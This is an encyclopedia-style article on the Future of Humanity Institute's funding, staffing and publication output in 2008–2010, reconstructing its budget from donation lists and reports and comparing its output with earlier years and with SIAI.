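# The Future of Humanity Institute's funding and output, 2008–2010

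## The institute, its staff and the 2008–2010 report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including how humanity might come to an early end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. At its largest, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, it had around 40 staff. From 2008 to 2010 it had two to four paid researchers, including Bostrom. FHI's Achievements Report for those years lists its publications, talks, visitors and policy advice.

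### A three-year project with two parents

Oxford set up FHI to run for three years, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there for most of its existence. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* puts the founding in June 2005, while FHI's own first report counts from November of that year.

The institute belonged to both the Faculty of Philosophy, its administrative home, and the James Martin 21st Century School, a university-wide umbrella for research on the problems of the coming century. The School provided the institute's first funding from a gift by the entrepreneur James Martin. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter Winter 2010* (2010), the School shortened its name to the Oxford Martin School in the summer of 2010 and relaunched that September. Here, "the Martin School" refers to the same body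 under either name.

FHI was a small part of the James Martin 21st Century School. The School's *Spring newsletter* (2009) lists fifteen member groups, working on subjects as varied as ageing, stem cells and ocean chemistry, and by the end of 2010 there were thirty. Most had a definite topic, but FHI's job, as Sandberg describes it, was to look out for long-term, overarching issues that the others did not cover. FHI also shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Littlegate House, which housed many small university research groups. For FHI's first years, the two groups worked so closely that it is hard to tell their staffs apart.

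The arrangement with the Faculty lasted nearly two decades and ended in a dispute. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is FHI's account, but the sequence of dates is clear enough.

### What FHI studied

When the Future of Humanity Institute published its first web page, it had filled only the director's post. The page listed four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, "maximizing human potential", the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the effects of future technologies. It mentioned artificial intelligence once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a technology that might change the human future.

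Over the next few years the four programmes became three interests. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer newsletter 2010* (2010), from about the time of the Achievements Report, describes FHI in terms of the same three.

Much of FHI's early work was on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities, such as memory or attention, above the normal level rather than to treat illness. Its first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and dealt with the ethics and social effects of enhancement. The Oxford team, formed jointly by FHI and the Uehiro Centre, took the part on cognition. Sandberg acknowledges that the team wanted to deliver what the grant required while keeping room for the questions it cared about more.

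Those questions were largely about catastrophe, for which FHI used two easily confused terms. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being across the world. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently and drastically lose its potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. The distinction matters for tracing money and output because a book or conference on global catastrophic risk could include a good deal on disasters that nobody expected to end humanity.

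FHI's remaining interest was in methods for reasoning about events that have never happened and may be very unlikely. Sandberg gives the example of physicists who calculate a tiny probability that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet. If the chance of a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic is much larger than the calculated probability, the result is far less reassuring than it seems. FHI researchers worked out the implications for such risk assessments.

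Some projects fell under more than one of these divisions. One was whole brain emulation, the proposed copying of a brain's structure into software that would work as the brain does. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008.

AI safety was not yet one of FHI's main subjects. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had talked about existential risk from AI for years, but that it became a core part of their academic research only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. The Achievements Report describes the institute just before it turned towards the AI work for which it became best known.

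### The Achievements Report and its two companions

The Achievements Report survives as a PDF in the Internet Archive. This section describes it from the accounts of two people who read it. Kaj Sotala (2011) went through it item by item in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, to decide whether to donate to FHI or to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Issa Rice, who compiled the first version of the FHI timeline, used the report as a source for several timeline entries.

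Sotala's summary covers publications, presentations, media appearances, academic visitors, policy advice and organised events. FHI named the philosopher David Chalmers, Michael Oppenheimer and Thomas Homer-Dixon among its visitors, and said it had to turn most applicants away for lack of space. Rice also found a list of websites FHI's members maintained and a mention of "about 10" donations from private individuals.

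The report was FHI's own list of what it had done, and neither reader found a budget in it. Sotala took FHI's income from a different document, which a commenter had pointed out, and could give no figure for 2010. Rice noted a rough number of donations but no amounts. The report also seems not to have measured the work's influence, since Sotala had to collect citation counts from Google Scholar.

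FHI seems to have written the report for people who would judge its results against its resources, probably funders. Sotala quotes a passage that opens "To appreciate the significance of what has been accomplished" and goes on to explain how few staff the institute had. The passage names no audience, so this is a guess from the tone of one paragraph.

Two other FHI reports fill some of the gaps.

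| Report | Period | Date | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 report | November 2005 to July 2007 | 18 July 2007 | Budgets and salaries by post; early workshops and publications |
| The 2008–09 annual report | 1 October 2008 to 30 September 2009 | About September 2009 | Itemised donations; who drew a salary |
| The Achievements Report | Probably two years ending in mid-2010 | Probably August 2010 | Output and staffing |

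The 2007 report is the most detailed about money, though readers were still trying to interpret the budget tables on page 77 years later. The 2008–09 annual report is the best source for a single year within 2008–2010 because it lists what each donor gave. Neither report covers the fourteen months from August 2007 to September 2008, which include one of FHI's most important early events, its international conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008.

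This run of reports stops after 2010. Rice found a later remark that an FHI staff member planned a new achievements report within a few months, but found no sign that it appeared. FHI did publish a short overview of its work in 2014 and a review of 2016.

### When FHI wrote the report, and which years it covers

At least one later reference work wrongly dates the 2008–2010 Achievements Report to 18 July 2007, before the period it covers. That is the date of the 2007 report, and somebody probably copied it across.

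The staffing passage gives a better date. FHI wrote that its newest researcher, Eric Mandelbaum, had been in post for only two months. Rice dates his arrival to June 2010, so FHI was writing in about August 2010. This fits the report's list of books, which includes the paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, released on 21 June 2010. The Internet Archive had a copy of the report by 16 May 2011, so it cannot be later than that. The August date is an inference and would shift by a few weeks if Mandelbaum started at the end of June, but nothing in the record points to a different season.

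The exact period the report covers is less clear. "2008–2010" could mean three calendar years, but FHI wrote of "the two-year period" when discussing staffing and "the past two years" when listing visitors. Two years before August 2010 is August 2008, just after the global catastrophic risks conference of 17–20 July. A start in August 2008 would explain why Sotala's list of three events omits the conference. It would also explain why the list omits a workshop on policy and global catastrophic risk on 21 July, which FHI helped to host, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website.

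A start in October 2008 may fit even better. FHI's annual report for 2008–09 covered the period from 1 October, so "2008–2010" could mean two of those reporting years, the second nearly complete. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, supports this reading because it is not among the books that Sotala found in the report. Rice dates its publication to 15 September 2008, so FHI could have listed it if the period had begun in August, and probably would have. But Rice's date comes from an online bookseller, and the difference between August and October is too small to affect much else.

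Sotala noticed that the report did not list the whole brain emulation roadmap and added it to FHI's tally anyway. The explanation for the conference, that 2008 was too early, is doubtful for the roadmap because of how FHI's technical reports are numbered. *Link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, a list on LessWrong, gives the roadmap as the third report of 2008, after the results of a survey at the July conference and the record of the workshop on 21 July. If FHI numbered its reports in order, the roadmap came out after both events, possibly inside the two-year period. Whatever its date, the roadmap may have been left out because it was not a book, journal article or book chapter, the kinds of publication in Sotala's summary.

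The Achievements Report probably covers only about two years of FHI's work in 2008–2010. It leaves out the first half of 2008, when FHI was preparing its largest event to date.

### Who worked there

Bostrom led the institute throughout and became a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2008. Sandberg was the other staff member who stayed throughout. Rice dates his arrival at FHI to January 2006, but the Faculty's staff profile, *Anders Sandberg*, lists a post at the Uehiro Centre on the ENHANCE project in 2006–07 and an FHI fellowship only from 2007. Both accounts can be true, because FHI and the Uehiro Centre ran Oxford's part of ENHANCE together.

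Rebecca Roache had been a research fellow since 2006, working on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. She was on maternity leave for the year before FHI wrote the Achievements Report. Mandelbaum, whom FHI chose from more than 170 applicants, arrived near the end of that year. Nicholas Shackel, who worked on theoretical ethics, and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who worked on decisions under uncertainty, had joined as fellows in December 2006. Hillerbrand left in October 2008.

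FHI concluded from this that "for half of the two-year period" its research staff had consisted of two people, Bostrom and Sandberg. It had a reason to stress this, since a long publication list looks better when the staff is small. The dates mostly support the claim. If Roache left around August 2009 and Mandelbaum started in June 2010, the two-person stretch lasted about ten months, which FHI rounded up to a year. Before that there were three researchers, or four for the few weeks until Hillerbrand left, assuming that Shackel had already gone. A rough estimate from the same dates, including the director and counting everyone as full-time, gives a little over five person-years of paid research in the two years.

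The two-person figure includes only researchers. FHI also had a projects officer, and its *Contacts* page directed questions about catastrophic risk to that officer.

FHI also had research associates, who were scholars affiliated with the institute but not paid by it. Robin Hanson, an economist, was paid by George Mason University in the United States, and Toby Ord, a philosopher, by an Oxford college. One commenter under Sotala's post assumed that FHI employed its associates, counted Roache and Mandelbaum among them, and wondered whether donations were paying for people with little interest in existential risk. Others corrected this. The 2008–09 annual report describes the associates as unsalaried, while Mandelbaum had held a paid post.

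The commenter's worry still had some basis. Mandelbaum worked mainly in the philosophy of mind and left FHI in July 2011, after about a year, for a regular philosophy job. Sandberg recalls, without naming anyone, that FHI's appointment panels included members of the Faculty from outside the institute, and that the need to satisfy them limited whom it could hire. In those years FHI also took on less relevant research "just to pay the bills". It had only three or four research posts to fill, so one appointment outside the core subjects took up a large share of its research capacity.

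## What FHI's own figures show about its income

The Achievements Report gives little information about who paid for these posts. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* cites it for "about 10" private donations but gives no total. Gifts varied widely in size. In the 2008–09 academic year, one donor gave more than £160,000, while FHI grouped its smallest gifts on a single line worth £780. So ten donations could have come to a few thousand pounds or several hundred thousand.

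### Donations in 2008–09

The 2008–09 annual report is much more useful. A commenter under Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* quoted the key passage from page 23. In it, FHI wrote that about half of its budget came from the Martin School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists", then listed the donations it had received during the academic year. The last column below treats "about half" as exactly half.

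| Donor | Amount | Share of donations | Share of estimated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropist 1 | £161,308 | 70% | 35% |
| Philanthropist 2 | £9,392 | 4% | 2% |
| Philanthropist 3 | £13,435 | 6% | 3% |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 | 20% | 10% |
| Other donations | £780 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Total | £230,987 | 100% | 50% |

FHI depended heavily on one person, its largest donor, who gave about 70% of the donations, or roughly a third of the whole budget. The other donations totalled less than £70,000.

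FHI identified its three philanthropists only by number. The only donor it named was the Bright Horizons Foundation, which gave £46,072. Rice's timeline also mentions the foundation and cites the same page, so two readers saw the name there. Neither noted where the foundation was based, who ran it or whether it gave the money for a particular project, and nothing else about it is on record.

Small gifts made up little of FHI's income in 2008–09. A commenter on Sotala's post who had considered donating found that only people in Great Britain could give directly. Americans had to give to a separate organisation and write in FHI's name, which left the commenter unsure that the money would arrive. The comment came at least two years after the donations in the table, so it is only weak evidence of why small donors gave so little.

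### From donations to a budget

The five lines add up to £230,987. If that was half of the budget, the whole was £461,974. The commenter converted this to $711,000, at about $1.54 to the pound, and Sotala put that figure into the post as FHI's funding for the year. It came from doubling the total of a list of donations, although without the working it looks like a number from FHI's accounts.

"About half" is loose, and the estimate moves a good deal with it. To get the total, one divides the donations by their share of the budget:

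| Donations as a share of the budget | Whole budget | Left for the Martin School to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | £577,000 | £346,000 |
| 50% | £462,000 | £231,000 |
| 60% | £385,000 | £154,000 |

In dollars, at the commenter's rate, the range is about $590,000 to $890,000.

The estimate can be checked against a footnote to Sandberg's history, in which he puts the Martin School's original grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The dates roughly match the Oxford Martin School's web page *The Future of Humanity Institute*, where the School wrote that it had funded FHI from the start in 2005 and that direct funding ended in 2012. Spread evenly, £1.3 million is about £217,000 a year over six years, or £186,000 over seven.

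Adding the School's average yearly payment to the donations gives an income of roughly £417,000 to £448,000, with donors providing 52% to 55% of it. This fits "about half" well and suggests that £462,000 is, if anything, slightly high. The check is rough because the School may not have paid the same amount each year; Sandberg describes a multi-year grant with later extensions. But for donations to have been only 40% of the budget, the School would have had to pay at least 60% more than its yearly average, which looks unlikely.

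### The earlier budgets

The same commenter found the actual budgets for FHI's first two years on page 77 of the 2007 report. They were £203,665 for November 2005 to November 2006 and £263,113 for the following year, a rise of 29%. The estimate for 2008–09 is 76% higher than the second budget.

FHI's income probably grew, but these amounts measure slightly different things. A budget is a plan for spending, while the 2008–09 estimate starts from money FHI received, whether or not it planned to spend it that year.

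The commenter suggested extrapolating from the early budgets to 2010, but two budgets are a weak basis for this. If the budget had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached about £382,000 in 2008–09 and £441,000 in 2009–10. If it had kept rising by the same percentage, it would have reached about £439,000 and then £567,000. For 2008–09, the £439,000 figure falls within the range above and the £382,000 figure just below it, which is mildly reassuring. But the two methods differ by more than £120,000 for 2009–10, and both assume that donors and the School would keep giving more.

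The commenter also noticed that FHI reported spending only £135,815 in 2006–07, about half of that year's budget. The commenter asked whether FHI had left money unspent and, if so, who kept it.

FHI may appear to have underspent because the £135,815 covers only part of the budget year. FHI dated the report 18 July 2007, and the budget year ran until November, so the figure covers at most about eight and a half months. At a steady rate, that would come to about £192,000 over the full year, still well short of the budget. But FHI may well have based the report on accounts from a month or two earlier. If those accounts stopped at the end of April, FHI was spending at a rate of £272,000 a year, slightly over budget. The commenter admitted they might have misread the tables, and the spending figure is too uncertain to show that FHI habitually underspent.

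### Where the money went

The commenter estimated FHI's salary bill for 2008–09 at about £180,000, using pay figures from page 77 of the 2007 report: about £50,000 for the director, £45,000 for a research fellow and £20,000 for a project officer. That left about £280,000 of the year's estimated budget unexplained.

The commenter did not show the calculation, but pay for a director, two fellows and two project officers would total exactly £180,000. FHI seems to have had only one projects officer, which would lower the total to £160,000 and widen the gap slightly. The pay figures were about two years old by then, though, and pay had probably risen, which would narrow the gap. Neither correction makes much difference.

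Another commenter replied with a list of other things FHI had to pay for:

- overheads, meaning what a university charges a research group for space, administration and services
- conferences and workshops
- travel for staff and perhaps for visitors
- pension contributions and payroll taxes.

The list is sensible, but it came from an outsider and had no amounts in it.

Two people closer to FHI did give amounts. In comments linked from *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk with FHI's researchers, put the cost of a postdoc (a fixed-term research post for someone with a doctorate) at about $200,000 for two years, or about £65,000 a year at the exchange rate above. This included salary, benefits, office space, support services and travel.

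The other figures are from a few years later. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records what FHI's day-to-day manager said about its costs. The manager put a year of a researcher's time at about £55,000 for salary, national insurance, pension, rent and bare essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, events and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. Shulman's estimate falls between the two, so the cost of a postdoc is one of the more reliable figures here.

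FHI had three researchers for most of 2008–09, counting Bostrom. At £77,000 each they would have cost £231,000, and the projects officer would bring the total to about £250,000. That leaves more than £200,000 of the £462,000 unaccounted for. The calculation is crude, because applying 2014 costs to 2009 makes the total too high, while treating a professor as if he cost no more than a postdoc makes it too low.

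A calculation from FHI's whole budget gives a similar result. In 2014 FHI had about £700,000 a year for 12 staff and all its activities, or £58,000 per person. At that rate, £462,000 would have supported about eight people, roughly twice as many as FHI employed in 2008–09.

So the reply settles that FHI's costs were well above its salaries, and that nobody should read the £280,000 as missing money. It does not show that FHI spent £462,000. Two items on the list also look smaller than one might expect:

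- **Conferences.** FHI held its big conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, before the financial year began.
- **Overheads.** Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI could usually get the university to waive "full economic costing" for posts that philanthropists paid for. Under this system, a project pays its full share of the university's running costs. FHI still owed rent and an infrastructure charge of £8,000 for each researcher-year. If the university treated donations the same way in 2009, about half of FHI's income carried fairly light overheads.

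FHI probably received more in 2008–09 than it spent. In the Achievements Report, it described itself as "understaffed for much of this period", and unfilled posts leave salary money unspent.

FHI could have had a surplus and still lacked the money to hire more people, because a two-year post required about £130,000 and a one-off gift does not guarantee a salary the year after. One commenter doubted that there could have been a surplus, since FHI's supporters were saying that it would hire more people if it had the money. Sandberg also calls the early years "funding-constrained". By 2014 FHI kept about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, and according to Beckstead it had recently drawn on its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. It had the same reason to save in 2009, though no record of its balance that year has been found.

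Doubling the donations may also overstate the budget. FHI wrote that donors provided about half of its budget "at the present time", which was around September 2009, but the list covers gifts from the whole academic year. Some of those gifts may have been meant to last more than a year. To illustrate, if the largest donor meant the £161,308 to last two years, only half of it would belong in the annual budget. Doubling the donations would then give about £300,000, which is much closer to what a staff of four should have cost.

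### The year without figures

No list of donations or figure for total income has been found for 2009–10, and 2008–09 is a poor guide because private donations were unusually high that year. Sandberg puts all gifts from private individuals before 2016 at £760,000. The three philanthropists and the small donors gave about £185,000 in 2008–09, nearly a quarter of that sum. The rest averages less than £60,000 a year over the other years.

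If private giving fell back to that level in 2009–10 and the Martin School paid its average amount, FHI's income was roughly £240,000 to £275,000. Extrapolating from the early budgets gave £441,000 or more. These estimates are so far apart that it is better to leave the year blank.

FHI was a unit of Oxford University and filed no public accounts of its own, whereas SIAI, as a US charity, filed yearly returns that anyone could look up. One of the commenters had looked for an English equivalent of those returns and found nothing.

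FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that the funders had asked FHI not to keep these reports online, although individuals could request them. He did not say when the funders had asked, so it is unclear whether this explains why no achievements report after the 2008–2010 one has turned up.

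## What funders' records and staff recollections add

The Martin School's newsletters and reports, along with later recollections from FHI's two longest-serving researchers, help explain where the School's half of the budget came from and why FHI wanted more private donations.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin was an IT entrepreneur who wrote more than 100 books and produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on FHI (Ough, 2025), the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and came to benefit from Martin's money.

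According to FHI folklore, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over. Ough's earlier magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, gives the dinner more prominence than the book does. By the time of the book, Bostrom stressed that there was no single turning point, and he could not recall which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so the story rests on second-hand memories.

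The James Martin 21st Century School wrote that Martin set it up in 2005 with a $100 million endowment. Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million, which looks like a later conversion, since $100 million was worth about £55 million in 2005. On either figure, the £1.3 million that FHI received from the School up to 2012 was about 2% of what Martin gave. Ough describes the first grant as enough for a few people for three years.

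According to Sandberg, Martin also argued for FHI in person when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research. This may have mattered as much as the money. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and at the start FHI had none of these. Sandberg gives no example of what Martin said or to whom, and he was writing about a benefactor. But the School extended FHI's grant well past the original three years, which is consistent with his account.

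In return for its funding, the School, under its director Ian Goldin, expected researchers to explain how their work could change the world, which it called the "so what?" question. It also helped pay for policy outreach. The policy advice FHI listed in its Achievements Report was therefore partly what its main funder had asked for.

The Oxford Martin School says in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) that its support ended in 2015, but elsewhere it gives 2012. The later date probably includes a second grant, for the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed. *Ideas into Action*, a report on the School's first ten years, lists that programme separately. The School's web page for it, *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, dates the grant from 2011 to 2015. Of the two grants, only FHI's original one paid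 for work in 2008–2010.

### The $50 million matching challenge

On 12 March 2009, during the year for which FHI's donations are known, Martin offered the James Martin 21st Century School another $50 million. He would match each new donation of at least $1 million one for one if it arrived before 12 March 2010. The School said that half of the matched funds would go to the research project and half to the School.

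"Matched funds" could have meant only Martin's contribution, or both his and the donor's. Under the first reading, if a donor gave $1 million to a project, the project would receive $1.5 million and the School would get the other $500,000. Under the second, the project would receive $1 million, no more than the donor had given. The first reading seems more likely, because the second would have given donors little reason to take part.

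FHI's usual donors gave far too little to meet the scheme's $1 million minimum, which was about £720,000 at the exchange rate newspapers used when they reported the pledge. FHI's largest donor in 2008–09 gave less than a quarter of that, and all its donors together gave about a third. The minimum was also more than FHI's whole estimated budget of £462,000.

The challenge raised the full $100 million, including Martin's half, and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* names the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft among the donors. The School received more than 35 applications and chose 19 projects. Its summer 2010 newsletter marked fifteen programmes as new and described newly funded projects on infectious disease, stem cells, migration and population at four existing groups. Those account for all 19, and FHI was not among them.

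### Who paid for Bostrom's second programme

The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was not on the list either. The Oxford Martin School announced the programme's approval on 26 August 2010, more than five months after the challenge closed, in *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010). It was then called the Programme on Future Technologies. Bostrom was to direct it with the computer scientist Bill Roscoe, and it would begin with the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks. The School named no donor and did not mention a match.

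The School's lists are consistent with this. The summer 2010 newsletter, published after the challenge, listed 29 groups, and the winter issue listed 30. The one addition was "Future Technologies". That winter, the Oxford Martin School still credited the challenge with nineteen programmes. The Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2011) for the following spring does not mention a donor to "Future Technologies".

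Bostrom's programme almost certainly did not win a match of its own, but it may have benefited indirectly. The School planned to spend its half of the matched funds partly on seed money for new research programmes, and its half of Martin's $50 million would have been $25 million. Sandberg puts the School's grant to Bostrom's programme at £1.2 million. The School could easily have paid that from the $25 million, but no record shows that it did.

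One private donor did contribute a supplementary £225,000 to the programme, according to Sandberg, who does not name the donor. The gift was well below the $1 million minimum. One possible candidate is Alexander Tamas. *Oxford - Postdoc Research Fellowship* (2012), a job notice that Sandberg forwarded to a mailing list in January 2012, advertised a three-year Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on the future of machine intelligence. FHI later put the full cost of a researcher at £77,000 a year, so three years would cost £231,000, only £6,000 more than the gift. This could be a coincidence, and the notice does not identify the funder.

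People outside Oxford did not know who the funders were either. *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a LessWrong post, described the programme as roughly a spin-off of FHI. One commenter asked whether monthly FHI donors should switch to the new programme, and whether it "already has a big donor".

### The ENHANCE grant

FHI's best-documented academic grant before 2010 is the European Union's funding for ENHANCE. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists a project on the ethics of human enhancement that was coordinated from Bristol. The entry's wording closely matches the ENHANCE website text quoted in a 2006 blog post, *EU ENHANCE project*, so this is almost certainly the same project.

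The researchers had applied under a 2004 EU call for work on science and society, which included a specific request for studies of research to enhance human mental and physical capacities. They proposed to cover cognition, mood, sporting performance and life extension. For each, they would describe what science could do or might soon do, assess the ethics, help policymakers and inform the public.

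No figure for the grant has been found. Even the total would be a poor guide to FHI's income, because the partners had to divide the grant among four subjects and FHI shared the Oxford part with the Uehiro Centre. Some of the money may never have passed through FHI's accounts.

Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's funding does not show whether FHI received EU money through ENHANCE. For 2005–2016 he attributes 60% to the Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors, which leaves nothing for the EU. But he also omits a large AI grant from 2015, so he could have omitted ENHANCE money too.

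ENHANCE ended in 2008 and probably made little or no difference to the 2008–09 budget. It could still have affected what FHI published in 2008–2010, since papers and books often come out a year or more after the grant that paid for them ends.

### Did the need for grants change the research?

Bostrom thought that FHI's funding affected what it worked on. In a 2011 online discussion, a potential donor doubted that much of an extra gift to FHI would go to research on AI risk. Bostrom replied that FHI's work was scattered largely because it had too little money it could spend as it chose and no guarantee of future funding. Without enough private gifts, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced FHI to do some work that was less relevant to the problems it cared about. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against it.

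Bostrom had an obvious motive for saying this, because it turned a weakness in FHI's record into a reason to donate. But he was also admitting that some of FHI's work was not what its supporters wanted, and he is unlikely to have invented that. It is less clear whether more private money would have fixed the problem.

FHI's figures for 2008–09 only partly fit his explanation. Half of that year's money came from the Martin School and half from philanthropists, and neither half was a conventional academic grant. If FHI did much work that year to satisfy academic funders, those funders apparently paid for very little of it.

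The two can be reconciled. Bostrom was writing in 2011, and private giving may have fallen since 2008–09. Applications also take up researchers' time even when they fail. The lack of guarantees was a real difficulty because FHI depended so much on one donor, and the figures support this part of Bostrom's explanation best.

Sandberg described much the same constraint in 2024, writing that FHI's members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers that other academics would recognise as proper work in their field. FHI had closed by then, so he was not asking for donations, but he was looking back on an institute he had helped to build. He also quotes Bostrom's 2011 reply in a footnote to explain the lack of focus. The two accounts are better treated as one shared view from inside FHI than as independent confirmation. Ough's history is not independent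 of them either, since he relied heavily on interviews with both men.

Human enhancement is the obvious test case because ENHANCE is the only academic grant from the early years that can be named. FHI would probably have worked on enhancement without EU funding, though the EU may have influenced how much it wrote about the subject and in what form. In 1998 Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to improve human beings, and he and Sandberg had belonged to the same online transhumanist community. FHI had also included enhancement on its first web page.

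FHI's later experience with ample funding gives both sides some support. Sandberg writes that unrestricted grants in 2017 and 2018 left it free to expand in the ways it thought would do most good, as Bostrom had predicted. Yet much of the 2018 grant went unspent, which Sandberg blames on the Faculty, which had limited capacity to handle hiring and later froze it. More donations in 2008–2010 would have paid for more researchers, but appointment panels that included outsiders would still have had to approve them.

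### FHI's later funders

Most of the funders now associated with FHI began funding it after 2010. The amounts below come from Sandberg, and the School also announced the 2018 pledge.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, second grant | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Effects of future technology |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' risk models |
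| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety |
| European Research Council | About 2015 | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity and training researchers |

The Future of Life Institute, a US charity, was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk. The Oxford Martin School put FHI's share at £1 million, less than Sandberg's $1.8 million. Smaller awards probably explain the difference, since the School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* reports that two other FHI projects also won money.

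Sandberg's percentages for 2005–2016 are misleading if applied to 2008–09. They would put private donors' share of FHI's funding at 20%, when it was about half, and Amlin's at another 20%, although Amlin did not start paying for another four years.

FHI's 2008–09 budget, estimated at £462,000, was small compared with the funding pledged in 2018. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, two linked US grant-makers, committed £6 million immediately and set aside the rest mainly for hiring. The School gave 2021 as the end date for at least part of the funding. Spread over three years, the full pledge would come to about £4.4 million a year, nearly ten times the 2008–09 budget, or about eight times after adjusting for inflation. The £6 million alone would provide £2 million a year, more than four times the earlier budget without adjusting for inflation. One year of the full pledge would roughly equal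 everything Sandberg records from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors between 2005 and 2016.

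## What the institute produced, and how it compared

The Achievements Report has no budget, but it has plenty of figures for output. Sotala copied these totals from it into *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*:

| Output | Number | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 22 | Those that FHI highlighted |
| Book chapters | 34 | In academic volumes |
| Books | 3 | Only one of them new |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Nearly one a week over two years |
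| Media appearances | About 100 | Since January 2009 |
| Policy advice | 23 | Groups or events that Bostrom or Sandberg advised |
| Events organised | 3 | Two of them on cognitive enhancement |

### What the counts hide

Two of the three books are the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, an essay collection that Bostrom edited with Savulescu. The third is a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, which first came out in 2002, three years before FHI was founded.

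*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Sandberg counts among the key achievements of FHI's early years, probably came out too early to be included. FHI's website for the book gives its publication date as 3 July 2008.

The chapters overlap too. Sotala names four of the volumes they appeared in, and two of those contain a chapter by Bostrom called "The Future of Humanity". It is 30 pages long in one and eight in the other, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's online publication list, so the shorter one is probably abridged. Another of the four, the *Oxford Handbook of Neuroethics*, came out in 2011, after FHI wrote the report, so the 34 chapters seem to include some that were not yet published.

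The 23 entries under "policy advice" cover a wide range of activities. Bostrom and Sandberg advised the UK Home Office, the Singapore prime minister's office and IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. But the entries also include Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and setting up a research network on enhancement within the Volkswagen Foundation. It is unclear how much any of these bodies acted on the advice.

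### Did FHI's output fall after 2007?

FHI's first report has much higher numbers. Sandberg gives its totals for the 20 months from November 2005 to July 2007 as 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations, with another 32 papers in preparation. The journal papers averaged two a month, compared with fewer than one a month in the Achievements Report.

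The arrival dates in Rice's timeline imply five to six person-years of research for the earlier period, about the same as for the later one, so staff numbers do not explain the drop.

FHI probably counted its output differently in the two reports. The 22 articles in the later report may be a selection, since Sotala writes that FHI "highlights" them. FHI listed reprints under a separate heading in the earlier report but counted a reissue as a book in the later one. It is also unclear how FHI treated very short pieces. Its online list has three entries for Bostrom's "Ethical principles in the creation of artificial minds", two of them only two or three pages long. If FHI counted such pieces as journal papers in the 2007 report, the 40 papers represent less work than 40 full-length papers would.

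Counting articles and chapters together avoids some of these problems. FHI produced 83 of them in the first 20 months, or about four a month, and 56 in the later two years, or a little over two a month. Output probably fell, but it may have fallen less than the journal figures suggest.

### The comparison with SIAI

In September 2011, Sotala was deciding whether to donate to FHI or SIAI and counted only "actual concrete outputs", which excluded successful fundraising and new hires. SIAI had no equivalent of the Achievements Report, so most of the data on SIAI came from its blog.

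This gave FHI an advantage, because it had already added up its talks and media appearances. Sotala thought FHI had far more of both than SIAI, which may well be true, but Sotala had only skimmed SIAI's blog for them and had no count to compare with FHI's totals.

For the publications, Sotala looked up citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. FHI's 22 journal articles had 59 citations between them:

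- "Cognitive Enhancement: Methods, Ethics, Regulatory Challenges", by Bostrom and Sandberg, had 39.
- "Probing the Improbable", the paper on errors in calculations of tiny risks, had five.
- The other 20 articles shared the remaining 15, and none had more than three.

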